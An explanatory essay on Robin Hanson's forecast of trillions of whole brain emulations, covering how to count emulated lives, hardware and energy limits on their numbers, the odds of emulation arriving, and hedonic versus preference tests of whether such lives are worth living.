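# How many emulated people there could be, and how sure anyone can be that their lives would be worth living

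## The emulation scenario and the claim about its lives

Whole brain emulation is a hypothetical technology for running a human mind as software. Engineers would scan a particular brain finely enough to record its cells and their connections, then build a computer model that processes signals as those cells do. A good enough model would respond to the world much as the original person would, so people could talk with it and persuade it to do a job. Older writers call the result an upload, and the economist Robin Hanson calls it an "em", short for emulation.

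Futurists and science fiction writers have discussed the idea for decades, and most have asked whether it is possible, whether an emulation would be conscious, and whether it would be the same person as the original. Hanson, who teaches at George Mason University, asked what sort of society emulations would form. He sketched an answer in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) and worked it out at length in *The Age of Em* (2016). He forecasts a population of billions or trillions of emulations, most of them copies of about a thousand people. They would work at least half their waking hours and earn barely enough to keep running. He also holds that their lives would be worth living. That last claim would matter a great deal if the forecast came true, but it is hard to check because it concerns the inner lives of people who do not exist yet.

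### Copying, speed and ending

An emulation is a program together with its stored state, and three properties follow from this that no human being has.

Anyone with blank hardware and access to an emulation's file can copy it, starting a second emulation with the same memories, skills and personality as the first. The two then diverge as their experiences differ. An instance is one running copy, from its start to its end. Copying removes most of the cost of raising and training workers, since one emulation can go through a childhood or an apprenticeship and thousands of copies can then use what it learned. Hanson expects firms to copy whole teams at once.

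In the book's *Introduction*, Hanson says emulations could plausibly run anywhere from a million times slower than a human to a million times faster, with the cost of running one proportional to its speed across that range. He expects the typical emulation to run at about a thousand times human speed. It would then experience a thousand subjective years, meaning years as it perceives them, in one calendar year. The era he describes might last only a year or two by the calendar but feel like millennia to the emulations living in it. Because cost is proportional to speed, a fixed hardware budget buys roughly the same amount of subjective time whether it runs one emulation at a thousand times human speed or a thousand at human speed.

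Finally, an operator can stop an instance by deleting it, storing it to restart later, or slowing it down so far that it costs almost nothing to run, which is what Hanson means by retirement. He thinks emulations could afford to save an archive copy of themselves at least every five subjective minutes. The most distinctive use of this property is the spur, a copy made for a short task and then ended or retired. Many spur tasks would take about a subjective hour, and at any one time most emulations would be spurs. Hanson thinks an emulation would not see a spur's end as a death, and would ask only whether it wanted to remember the work. By contrast, *Superintelligence 18*, a January 2015 post for an online reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about machine intelligence, describes switching off a copy as in a sense killing a person.

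The number of human beings, the number of human lives and the total years lived rise roughly together, but for emulations these measures can differ widely. A trillion instances might each have a whole career, or most might last a single hour and be part of the lives of far fewer continuing people.

### Why pay falls and numbers rise

The economic argument goes back to Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than total output. Human populations in rich countries have escaped this for two centuries, partly because children take decades to raise and people have chosen to have few of them. Neither limit applies to emulations, which can be copied at once. Suppose a job pays several times what it costs to run a worker. Anyone with spare hardware can then profit by starting another copy of an emulation that is good at the job. As more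 copies compete for the work, the wage drops. Copying stays profitable until the wage is close to subsistence, which for an emulation is just enough to cover the hardware, energy and upkeep it needs to keep running.

In a passage reproduced on the economics site Econlib, Hanson points out that the most skilled emulations can be as plentiful as any others, so the wage premium that able workers now earn should mostly vanish. He estimates that once a thousand humans have been scanned and a thousand useful adjustments to their minds are available, almost all wages should be within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities.

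Low pay does not stop the population from growing. Hanson estimates that the economy might double every month or so, and that most of this growth would consist of additional emulations. If the population grew as fast as the economy, it would go from ten billion to a trillion in about seven months, so the difference between "billions" and "trillions" is small within the scenario. Hanson writes of many billions and perhaps trillions. He also notes that the size of the typical community in each era has been roughly the square of the size in the era before: foragers lived in bands of twenty to fifty, farmers in villages of about a thousand, and industrial people in cities of about a million, which suggests communities of a trillion next. He calls predictions of this kind fantastic and says that they rest on a few poorly understood data points. An estimate based on the hardware that a brain model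 needs is more reliable than this extrapolation.

All of this depends on assumptions that Hanson states openly. Enough emulations must be willing to copy themselves, and he argued in 1994 that selection would favour uploads who value life even when it is hard or short. Emulations must also not organise to limit their numbers, markets must be competitive, and regulation must be light. A world government that policed copying could prevent the outcome, though he thinks the necessary surveillance would be hard to manage.

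Most emulations would be poor, but unlike the poor of the past, they would live and work in very beautiful virtual surroundings, without intense hunger, cold, illness or pain. They would also work perhaps twelve hours in each subjective day and risk having a copy of their mind stolen and tortured. People who hear only about the low wages will probably imagine a worse life than Hanson describes, or a better one if they hear only about the surroundings.

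### The exchange under Armstrong's post

Hanson's plainest statement about the value of these lives comes from an argument on LessWrong, a discussion forum. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had published a short post there titled "Malthusian copying: mass death of unhappy life-loving uploads". GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading the forum, dates the post to 2 July 2012, four years before Hanson's book.

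Hanson replied that Armstrong seemed committed to thinking that most animals and most humans in history had lives not worth living. Armstrong answered that he would have preferred those lives to be better rather than more numerous, but he did not address whether they were worth living. He added that he was not asking for a future full of people like himself. He would gladly accept one without mathematicians, academics or a copy of him if that avoided a world with little individual choice, a great deal of death and possibly a lot of pain. Hanson allowed that they might disagree about how to trade the number and length of lives against their quality, and said that his main aim was to predict what would happen under light regulation.

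Another participant then asked him whether people should work to bring this future about or to avoid it. Hanson said his answer depended on the alternative. When the participant proposed life now as the alternative, Hanson objected that nobody faces that choice, but he took the question as a comparison between humanity continuing without emulations and emulations arriving as he envisions. He wrote that the second history would add "trillions of ems with lives worth living" to the billions of humans who would exist anyway with a similar quality of life, and that this sounded good to him.

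This sentence contains a number, a level of welfare and a judgement that the sum is good. Each could be true while the others are false, and each needs a different kind of support.

The number of emulated people is a forecast that depends on engineering, economics, and whether an hour-long spur (a temporary copy) counts as one of the trillions.

Hanson describes the emulations' level of welfare with the phrase "lives worth living". A life is worth living if it is better for the one who lives it than a life with no welfare in it, good or bad. A life at the neutral level is neither worth living nor worth not living. Hanson's phrase puts the emulations above that level but does not specify how far above. There is disagreement about what welfare consists of. On a hedonic account it is the balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience, while on a preference account it is getting what one wants,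 or would want after informed reflection. Armstrong's title shows how much the choice of account can affect the verdict, because an upload that is unhappy and loves life could fall below the neutral level on the hedonic account and above it on the preference account, even if everyone agreed on the facts of its psychology.

It can be hard to judge whether even one's own life has been worth living. In the same thread, a 56-year-old translator with a dull job, a husband, a cat and a holiday to look forward to could not tell whether the good in those years had outweighed the bad. The translator did not want to die, but would have asked anyone proposing to create a second person to live the same life why on earth they would want to. This is only one anecdote, but it shows that wanting to go on living is different from judging that a life was worth starting, and Hanson's claim is about starting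 trillions of lives. It also shows why a bare yes or no is not a good answer. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, and someone in the translator's position can have a credence of 0.5 that a life is worth living without being confused.

The judgement that the sum is good also needs an ethical premise. A writer at Econlib (2009), discussing an earlier Malthusian forecast of Hanson's, took him to care about aggregate rather than per-capita welfare, and so to see no doom in it. Suppose eight billion humans have a lifetime welfare of 10 each, on a scale where zero is the neutral level, and a trillion emulations join them at 1 each. Total welfare rises from 80 billion to 1,080 billion, while the average falls from 10 to about 1.07, so the change is good if judged by the total and bad if judged by the average. If the emulations are instead at minus 1, the total falls to minus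 920 billion, a catastrophe because there are so many of them. A small mistake about the neutral level therefore matters most to anyone who reasons from totals, as Hanson seems to.

Hanson and Armstrong were also comparing different things. Hanson compared a world with emulations to a world without them, with humans equally well off in both. Philosophers call such a change mere addition. Armstrong had in mind a third world, with fewer and better lives. A person can agree with Hanson that the addition is an improvement and still prefer Armstrong's world. The exchange therefore did little to test the middle claim, about the level of welfare, because Hanson asserted it and Armstrong argued about something else.

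### How Hanson evaluates the scenario in his book

Hanson returns to the question in *Choices*, a chapter near the end of *The Age of Em*, where he writes that whether the era is good or bad depends on the criteria one uses. It doesn't matter to people who care little about anything beyond the near future, and for those who care mostly about the very distant future it matters mainly through its effects on later ages. For everyone else, he starts with the standard people apply without thinking about it. Bain and colleagues (2013) asked people to evaluate possible futures for 2050 and found that they cared mainly about how warm, honest and friendly people would be. They gave little weight to pleasure, poverty, freedom, disease or suicide. Hanson suspects that such answers are partly a way to show respect for social norms. A standard that gives so little weight to pleasure and suicide cannot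 help much in deciding whether a life is worth living.

Hanson judges that the emulations do well by that intuitive standard and also by a utilitarian one, which he describes as how many creatures find their lives worth living. His stated reason is that productive people are happier. This is a generalisation about human workers, and he applies it to a population that competition has filtered for productivity far more severely than any labour market has yet done. In 2012 Hanson wrote that the lives would be worth living, whereas the book's utilitarian standard counts those who think their lives are. The wording in the *Introduction* is similarly cautious: "To most ems, it seems good to be an em." The two claims mean nearly the same thing on some preference accounts, but they differ on a hedonic account because a person can be wrong about the balance of their own experience.

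Hanson asks only that readers try to understand the emulation era before they reject it. In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 18*, he compares someone who recoils from the era to a parent tempted to disown a child. The parent should first study how the child lives and ask whether the value at stake is a core one or an opinion picked up along the way. Readers should likewise consider the era from the point of view of its typical residents, learning what they enjoy and take pride in and listening to what they would criticise in ours. If readers still want to disown these descendants, Hanson says he cannot confidently tell them they are wrong.

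This is good advice against mistaking an unfamiliar way of life for a bad one. It helps less with the neutral level, because a selection effect distorts what the residents report. Employers copy the minds that take to the work, so anyone who later asks the population how it feels will hear mostly from those minds.

A forecaster testing Hanson's sentence does best to start with the count, since the share of lives worth living depends on what is treated as one life. The next step is to choose a test for welfare. This has to come before the evidence, because an emulation's cheerful report about its work supports different conclusions on a hedonic account and a preference account. Nearly all the evidence comes from human beings, so the forecaster then needs to adjust it for the ways emulations would differ from them. When these parts are combined, the size of the population is less reassuring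 than it seems, because individual luck averages out over trillions of lives but uncertainty that affects all of them at once does not. This shared uncertainty includes whether emulations feel anything and where the neutral level lies. Finally, the forecaster has to state the result so that a reader can tell which of these doubts remain in it.

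## Counting lives and estimating the population

Forecasters have to choose what to count before they can estimate how many emulated people there could be. On the same hardware, the number of copies running at one moment, the number started over the whole era, and the number of human-length lives can differ by many powers of ten.

### Instances, lifetimes and subjective years

Suppose an emulation running at human speed makes 1,000 copies of itself every morning, each of which works for one day and then ends. Over a year, the 365,000 copies experience a total of 365,000 days, or 1,000 years. Adding the original's own year gives about 1,001 subjective years, or about twelve and a half lifetimes of 80 years each. At any moment during the year, 1,001 instances are running. Someone who regards the copies as branches of one person would count only one life.

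The 1,001 running at once are like a country's population, while the 365,000 are more like its births in a year. The number of instances depends mostly on how finely managers divide the work. If the same 1,000 spurs at a time worked one-hour shifts around the clock, there would be 8.76 million instances in the year but still only 1,001 subjective years.

Counting lifetimes is difficult because a spur remembers a past that it did not live through as a separate being. Suppose a one-day spur is copied from an emulation that is thirty subjective years old. If the spur's life includes everything it remembers, 365,000 such spurs have lived nearly 11 million years in total, though only a tiny part of that experience took place. If its life begins when the copy starts, it includes no childhood or family, and there is only one working day to evaluate.

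Whether we count instances or persons can reverse the answer to Hanson's question. Suppose the original has a very good year and each of its 365,000 spurs has a slightly unpleasant day. Counted by instances, one life in 365,001 is worth living. Counted as one person, the life is worth living if the good year outweighs the spurs' combined thousand years of slightly unpleasant days. The two counts give different answers from the same facts, even before considering whether a copy loses anything when it is ended, which is a question about welfare.

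Counting subjective years avoids most of this, because each stretch of experience is counted once, whoever it belongs to. But strictly speaking, "worth living" describes lives rather than years, so a forecaster who counts in years must still say how to group them into lives. The safest practice is to estimate subjective years and also report the number of instances running at once and the typical length of an instance. Readers can work out the other counts from those figures.

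Shiller (2026) faces the same choice for AI systems in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. By digital minds he means systems with observable traits such as agency, personality and intelligence, whether or not they feel anything. He considers measuring their scale by the number of individuals, the amount of cognitive work, the total welfare at stake or the effect on society. He mainly counts individuals, which he identifies by their social or economic role. If one model on one cluster of chips talks to a hundred people as a hundred different virtual friends, he counts a hundred minds.

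Counting virtual friends rather than the clusters that run them suits a study of how people will react to such systems, because users interact only with the friend. But it is a poor guide to how much experience there might be. Shiller assumes that a virtual friend is active for six hours a week, so 28 of them run for as many hours as one mind that never stops. When he weights his counts by active hours and by a score for how mind-like each system is, virtual friends and robot pets dominate his median projection, overtaking role-playing characters, which are more numerous but exist only briefly. Hour-long spurs would distort a count of emulations in the same way.

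### Whether identical copies add experience

Counting subjective years assumes that two copies running for a day produce two days of experience. In *Quantity of Experience* (2006), Nick Bostrom considered the hardest case for that assumption, in which two brains are in exactly the same state. He calls the view that they have two experiences, alike in every quality, Duplication, and the view that they share a single experience Unification.

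Unification has some intuitive support. Two copies of a novel contain one story, and no one could tell from the inside whether one brain or two were producing their present experience. If an experience is nothing more than what it feels like, a second occurrence seems to add nothing.

Bostrom defends Duplication partly by considering a universe so large that every possible human experience occurs somewhere in it. On Unification, nobody in such a universe could add or remove any experiences, so torturing a person would create no new pain. A defender of Unification could reply that torture is wrong for some other reason, such as the torturer's intentions, but they would then be abandoning the ordinary view that more pain is bad.

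The dispute makes little difference to the spurs in the example above. Copies stay identical only while they receive the same inputs and the software runs the same way, so spurs with different tasks diverge almost at once. The dispute matters more where engineers run the same computation repeatedly. If three machines run an emulation in step to catch hardware errors, a calendar year at human speed contains three subjective years on Duplication and one on Unification. If a firm replays one saved day a thousand times with the same inputs, the total is a thousand days on Duplication and one on Unification.

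Unification also needs a rule for which experiences count as one. If it covers only brains in exactly the same state, one stray signal in each of those thousand replays would turn one day of experience into a thousand. If it also covers similar experiences, its defenders have to say how similar they must be. Bostrom suggests that when a second computation is only partly separate from the first, there may be a fractional number of experiences. Fractions can be included in a count of subjective years but not in a count of instances. A forecaster can avoid taking sides by reporting exact repeats separately.

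### From electricity to emulations

The computing power available sets a ceiling on the population. Engineers measure it in FLOP/s, the number of basic arithmetic operations (floating-point operations) that a machine performs each second. Let P be the electrical power that runs emulations, in watts, and let E be the efficiency of the hardware, in FLOP/s per watt. Let C be the computation that one emulation needs to run at human speed, and s its speed as a multiple of human speed. The hardware supplies PE operations a second and each emulation uses Cs of them, so the number running at once is

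N = PE / (Cs).

Each emulation lives through s subjective years per calendar year, so a population of N emulations lives through Ns = PE/C subjective years per calendar year. This total does not depend on the speed s.

If emulations used one terawatt of power (P = 10¹² watts), for example, they would consume nearly 30 per cent of world electricity production, which Shiller puts at about 30,000 terawatt-hours a year, an average of 3.4 terawatts. If E is 10¹² FLOP/s per watt, PE is 10²⁴ FLOP/s. The table gives the results for three values of C, and the efficiency needed to run a trillion emulations on the same terawatt.

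| C (FLOP/s) | Running at human speed | Running at 1,000 times human speed | E for a trillion at human speed | E for a trillion at 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 1 billion | 1 million | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁸ |
| 10¹⁸ | 1 million | 1,000 | 10¹⁸ | 10²¹ |
| 10²² | 100 | 0.1 | 10²² | 10²⁵ |

The "human speed" column also gives the number of subjective years lived per calendar year, whatever speed the emulations run at. The typical emulation in Hanson's forecast runs a thousand times faster than a human, so a trillion of them at once would need a thousand times the hardware of a trillion at human speed.

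Whether the machines in the top row already deliver "trillions" depends on what is counted. At a billion subjective years per calendar year, they could run a trillion hour-long spurs in about six weeks, but a trillion eighty-year lives would take them 80,000 years.

The example assumes an efficiency of 10¹² FLOP/s per watt, which is about ten times better than current hardware achieves on the kind of work brain simulation requires. Brain simulation involves scattered and irregular updates, so the relevant comparison is with ordinary 32-bit circuits. On Nvidia's older H100 chip, these perform about 67 trillion operations a second at 700 watts, or roughly 10¹¹ per watt. Chips reach higher figures with circuits designed for multiplying large, regular blocks of numbers, as AI models do. By Shiller's figures, Nvidia's B200 chip draws 1,000 watts and performs up to 4.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second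 on 16-bit numbers, or 4.5 × 10¹² per watt. It reaches 1.8 × 10¹³ per watt on 4-bit numbers, but only 4 × 10¹⁰ on 64-bit numbers. The example also ignores cooling and idle time.

Further gains are likely. Shiller reports that energy efficiency is rising by about 40 per cent a year. At that rate, a thousandfold improvement takes about twenty years and a millionfold improvement about forty. But physics limits conventional designs, because erasing a bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat. At room temperature, a joule is enough for at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures, and one arithmetic operation normally erases tens of bits or more, so the limit is around 10¹⁹ operations per joule. The efficiency of 10¹⁵ in the top row is well within this limit, and 10¹⁸ is close to it. Values from 10²¹ upwards would need reversible computers, which avoid erasing information. *Monte Carlo model of brain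 emulation development* (Sandberg 2014) found that projections of past efficiency trends begin to approach or pass the limit after 2050.

### How much computation one emulation needs

The three values of C differ by a factor of ten million, more than any other term in the formula is likely to vary this century. They differ this much because nobody knows how much biological detail an emulation has to reproduce.

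Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008) listed the options by level of detail. A network of simple spiking neurons needs about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and a model of each cell's detailed electrical behaviour needs about 10²². Modelling the chemistry inside cells needs even more computation. Most experts at the workshop behind the roadmap expected the right level to be near detailed electrical behaviour, and Sandberg centred his later model on that level. If they are right, the number of emulations in the worked example is closer to a hundred than a billion.

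Shiller takes the figure of 10¹⁵ from a 2020 report by Joe Carlsmith, who surveyed ways of estimating the computation needed to match the brain's abilities in a brain-like way. A program could do that without emulating a particular person. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which matches a system's outputs, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs at some chosen level of detail. Its example is a language model trained on a person's diary, which can imitate the writer's style but will probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits. Carlsmith's figure is therefore better treated as the computation an emulation might need after heavy optimisation than as what an early one would need.

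Zanichelli and colleagues expect that a biophysically detailed model of a whole human brain would need an exascale computer to run in real time, meaning one that performs at least 10¹⁸ operations a second. Their figures for individual neurons help to explain why the estimates differ:

- The simplest common model, which adds up incoming signals and fires at a threshold, takes 4 to 40 operations per millisecond. For 86 billion neurons that is between 3 × 10¹⁴ and 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, close to Carlsmith's figure.
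- The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks the ion channels in a cell's membrane, can take over a thousand operations per millisecond, or roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Dividing each neuron into five compartments brings this to about 4 × 10¹⁷.

Synapses, the connections between neurons, can require far more computation than the neurons themselves. If the software updates each of 170 trillion synapses ten thousand times a second, using eight operations each time, the synapses require 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Most of these updates accomplish nothing, because a typical neuron fires only about once a second. If the software instead updates a synapse only when a signal arrives, at a hundred operations per signal, the synapses require about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which is less than the neurons require. This choice alone changes C by a factor of about thirty.

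None of these sums includes long-term learning, and Zanichelli and colleagues note that current models also largely omit neuromodulation, the slower chemical signalling that adjusts how neurons respond. An emulation would have to form lasting memories to work in Hanson's economy, so it would need more computation than these sums allow for. But engineers might find shortcuts that lower the figure. For early emulations, 10¹⁸ seems a better central guess than 10¹⁵, though the true figure could be much higher or lower.

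The main constraints may be memory capacity and the speed of connections between chips, rather than arithmetic. Zanichelli and colleagues identify these two as the chief hardware bottlenecks now for simulating mammalian brains. If each of 170 trillion synapses takes up 16 bytes, one emulation occupies 2.7 petabytes. Holding that in the fast memory of H100 chips, at 80 gigabytes each, takes about 34,000 chips drawing 24 megawatts. A terawatt would then support about 42,000 emulations, even if they needed very little arithmetic.

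Designers could certainly build machines with more memory per watt, so this number will rise. It also shows where speed no longer cancels out. An emulation running at a hundredth of human speed still has to store its whole brain state, so unless cheap storage will do, each subjective year costs more than at full speed.

The largest existing simulation provides a check that does not depend on advertised chip performance. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a model by Lu and colleagues with 86 billion simplified neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. It ran on about 14,000 graphics processors, 65 to 119 times slower than real time. If each processor drew 300 watts, running the model at human speed with the same efficiency would take 270 to 500 megawatts, so a terawatt would support only 2,000 to 3,700 such models. Lu's team inferred the wiring from coarse brain imaging, so the model does not emulate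 any particular person.

Shiller estimates the supply of computing from chip production instead of electricity. He puts the world's relevant capacity in 2025 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP/s, about an eightieth of what the worked example assumes. His scenarios for 2050 range from 10²³ to 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP/s, and he allots between 0.001 and 10 per cent of the total to digital minds. That is enough to run between about a thousand and about 310 billion minds at once if each needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or between one mind and 310 million if each needs 10¹⁸. The highest of these figures is below a trillion, but he treats his scenarios as lower bounds because they leave out the possibility that AI speeds up hardware research.

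### What subsistence pay and growth rates add

Hanson derives a large population from wages, so the formula can also be checked against the price of electricity. An emulation at human speed draws C/E watts. Shiller uses an average price of about 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. At that price, drawing one kilowatt for a year costs about $1,750.

With E = 10¹², an emulation with C = 10¹⁵ draws a kilowatt, so a subjective year costs $1,750 in electricity. That would undercut almost any human worker in a rich country. At C = 10¹⁸ the electricity costs $1.75 million a year, and at 10²² it costs $17.5 billion. Employers would then have no reason to run emulations, so the copying that Hanson's argument depends on would never start, even though a terawatt might physically support a million emulations at C = 10¹⁸.

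The calculation also gives the population at the point where copying becomes profitable. If the competing human worker earns $50,000 a year, an emulation can match that only if it draws less than about 28 kilowatts, ignoring the cost of hardware. A terawatt then supports about 35 million emulations at human speed. This number doesn't depend on C, because a higher C only delays the point at which chips are efficient enough. Running a trillion emulations on the same terawatt would leave one watt for each. The electricity for a subjective year of work would then cost $1.75, and at subsistence the wage would not be far above that. A population in the trillions therefore implies that the price of labour falls by a factor of nearly thirty thousand, unless the power supply grows a great deal.

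It could grow, if Hanson is right that the economy would double every month. But without gains in efficiency, electricity production would have to double every month too. Starting from 3.4 terawatts, it would exceed all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, about 174,000 terawatts, in sixteen months. This growth could last the year or two that Hanson expects the era to take, but not much longer without large gains in efficiency. The doubling time affects how soon a population could reach its maximum size, but that maximum still depends on P, E and C.

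### Long-run totals

These limits still matter even though some published totals are far larger than a trillion, because those totals add up lives over the whole future, often across many star systems.

Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, estimates how many "human-life-equivalents" the Earth, the solar system, the galaxy and the reachable universe could each support. For digital people on Earth, he assumes that 1 per cent of the sunlight is available and that a digital mind needs about as much power as a human brain, which gives 140 trillion lives at a time. His text gives the brain's power as 20 watts, but the footnote that calculates the 140 trillion divides by 12. Dividing by 20 gives about 85 trillion.

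In terms of the formula, Newberry sets C/E at 12 to 20 watts. If C is 10¹⁵, that requires an efficiency of at least 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s per watt, which hardware might reach in the next few decades. If C is 10¹⁸, it requires at least 5 × 10¹⁶. He also assumes a power supply of about 1,700 terawatts, roughly five hundred times the world's present electricity production. These two assumptions raise the estimated population from the millions or billions in the worked example to more than a hundred trillion.

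The rest of the increase comes from how long digital people last and how far they spread. Newberry treats the number of people alive at once as the number of lives per century, so each life is roughly a hundred years of experience. He estimates about 10¹⁸ lives if digital people last a million years on Earth. His estimate rises to 10³⁰ for the solar system and 10⁵⁴ for the reachable universe.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom estimated that a civilisation spreading through the reachable universe could perform at least 10⁸⁵ operations. A brain emulation running at 10¹⁸ operations a second uses about 10²⁷ in a hundred subjective years, so this would be enough for a total of 10⁵⁸ emulated lives. Newberry points out that this is the number of people who could exist, not a forecast of how many will. Neither total supports Hanson's claim about a population living within a couple of calendar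 years, mostly in a few dense cities on Earth, but they do show that a mistake about whether emulated lives are good could eventually affect far more than trillions of people.

### The chance that emulations come at all

Everything so far assumes that people can make emulations and want to run them in bulk. The probability of that needs a separate estimate, because averaging worlds with no emulations and worlds with trillions gives a number that fits neither kind of world.

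Sandberg made an early attempt to estimate when emulation might arrive by generating 100,000 possible histories. For each one, he randomly drew the level of detail an emulation needs, a computing budget between a million and a billion dollars, and a future course for the price of computing. He also drew a date within thirty years for the start of serious scanning research, and how long scanning and neuroscience would then take. Emulation arrived in each history once the hardware, scanning technology and neuroscience were all ready.

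Among the histories where emulation arrived, half had it before 2064, and the middle half of the dates fell between 2053 and 2080. In 20 per cent of all histories, it never arrived because computers never became good enough. The chance of emulation by 2064 across all histories was therefore about 40 per cent. When Sandberg used different historical data on computer prices, the share of histories without emulation rose to 51 per cent, and the chance of emulation by 2059 was about 25 per cent.

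Such a large shift from changing one dataset is a reason not to rely on the exact percentages. Sandberg says that the inputs are his own guesses. He also leaves out the possibility that brain emulation is impossible in principle, because he thinks nobody can estimate it. The model is still useful for showing what the answer depends on. Hardware was the last obstacle overcome in 56 per cent of histories, neuroscience in 35 per cent, and scanning in most of the rest.

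As of 2025, scanning and neuroscience still had a long way to go. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to trace its connections is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the brain. Imaging it produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Software found about 16,000 cells in it, but human experts had corrected only 104 of them at the original release, which took more than three and a half hours per neuron. Scanning an entire human brain within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes working in parallel.

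The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in the original map of the nervous system of *C. elegans*, a small worm, to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, reconstructing all the neurons in one human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace. More automation could greatly reduce that cost, since most of the remaining work is checking what software has already done.

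A harder problem is that a wiring diagram does not show how each neuron behaves. In small animals, researchers can record neural activity and fit their models to it. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a human brain will never be feasible, so builders would have to infer each cell's behaviour from its structure and molecules. Nobody yet has a general method for doing this, even in simpler animals. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

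On the project page *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Schons says that writing the report changed his mind and that he now finds emulation at human scale "genuinely plausible" within his lifetime. But Hanson's forecast requires emulations that keep particular people's memories and skills, and a generic human-scale brain model could exist without doing so. The report does not discuss preserving personality. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in its profile *Whole brain emulation*, thinks people will probably be able to emulate brains this century unless other kinds of AI come first and change the course of events.

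Hanson's argument depends on emulations being the cheapest way to get skilled work done, a condition that matters more to the size of the population than to whether emulation is feasible. A language model with 405 billion parameters needs about 8 × 10¹³ operations to process a hundred tokens, or roughly 75 words, by the rule that Shiller uses. (The figure in his table is ten times higher.) An emulation running at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s uses about twelve thousand times as much computation as a model processing a hundred tokens every second. The comparison matters even if such a model can't match a skilled person. If AI can do a job at a small fraction of what an emulation costs, the wage for that job falls below the emulation's subsistence level and employers stop making copies.

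Emulations might still keep some of the market if customers insisted on dealing with a human mind, governments restricted other forms of AI, or engineers brought C down far enough to compete. Shiller considers a world of human-like workers such as Hanson's possible, but he thinks it equally possible that specialised tools with little personality or agency will do most cognitive work, and he doubts that future AI systems will follow biological models. People might also pay to have themselves or their relatives emulated after death. Shiller includes uploads among the "avatars" that could stand in for the dead and expects them to remain a niche product. Such demand could support thousands or even millions of emulations, but it would not tend to keep growing until wages fell to subsistence.

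Progress in AI also makes emulation easier. Automated image analysis has already driven much of the fall in the cost of tracing neurons, and more capable systems could speed up the neuroscience. But 80,000 Hours warns that data gathered for emulation could help people build brain-inspired AI before anyone finishes an emulation. Advanced AI may therefore make it more likely that someone eventually emulates a human being, but less likely that emulations ever fill the labour market.

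A forecaster should give separate probabilities for whether a human emulation will ever exist and whether employers would then copy emulations by the billion. If these are, for illustration, 0.5 and 0.1, the chance of a population on Hanson's scale is 0.05. Multiplying 0.05 by a billion gives an expected population of 50 million, but a population of about that size is unlikely under these assumptions. It is more informative to say that there is a one in twenty chance of billions of emulations, and otherwise there will be few or none. Sandberg's model stops at the first working emulation, so it doesn't estimate the second probability. That estimate is probably now the more doubtful of the two, because AI systems already do some of the work that Hanson assigned to emulations.

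## Pleasure, preference and the neutral level as tests of a life worth living

Low pay does not by itself make a life bad. Wages matter because of what they buy, whereas welfare consists of whatever is good for a person in itself, a distinction that the Happier Lives Institute draws in *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025). People disagree about which things those are. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) sorted the answers into three families that philosophers still use: hedonic accounts, preference accounts, and objective-list accounts, on which some things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them.

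For most people alive today, the choice of account may make little difference, since pleasant lives also tend to contain friendship, achievement and satisfied wishes. The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda *Mind and Value* raises the possibility that the leading accounts diverge sharply only over very unusual, imaginary lives. But an emulation's life could easily be unusual in ways that make them diverge. Suppose an emulation is awake for sixteen hours of each subjective day. It spends ten hours on work that feels slightly unpleasant and the other six pleasantly. It wants to go on living, and it endorses its work, meaning that it is glad to be doing the job when it thinks about it.

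### Adding up experience

On a hedonic account, this emulation's welfare depends only on how its experience feels. Let h(t) be the pleasantness of its experience at moment t, with pleasant moments positive, unpleasant moments negative, and moments that are neither at zero. If its life lasts for a subjective time T, its lifetime welfare is

W = ∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt,

and the life is worth living if W is greater than zero. When h stays constant through each hour, the integral reduces to a sum. Score the working hours at −1 each, the leisure hours at +1 and sleep at 0. The daily total is then 10 × (−1) + 6 × (+1) = −4. If all its days are like this, its life is not worth living on a hedonic account, however much it wants to carry on.

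The formula follows the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who measured pleasures and pains mainly by their intensity and duration, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains. It requires an intensity scale with a true zero, which most scales lack. Multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves the sign of W unchanged, but adding a constant c to every score adds cT to the total and can change its sign. If the true zero is a quarter of a point lower than we thought, each of the emulation's sixteen waking hours gains 0.25, and its daily total rises from −4 to zero. The error does not average out over a longer life, because it is the same in every hour.

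Pleasure and pain also need a common unit. If an hour of the emulation's leisure offsets k hours of its work, its life is worth living when 6k exceeds 10, or k exceeds about 1.67. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) suggest that evolution may have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal improves those chances nearly as much. Someone who scores the best hour of their life at +10 and the worst at −10 may then be using units of different sizes above and below zero. The Global Priorities Institute also asks whether the felt intensity of experiences is a single quantity.

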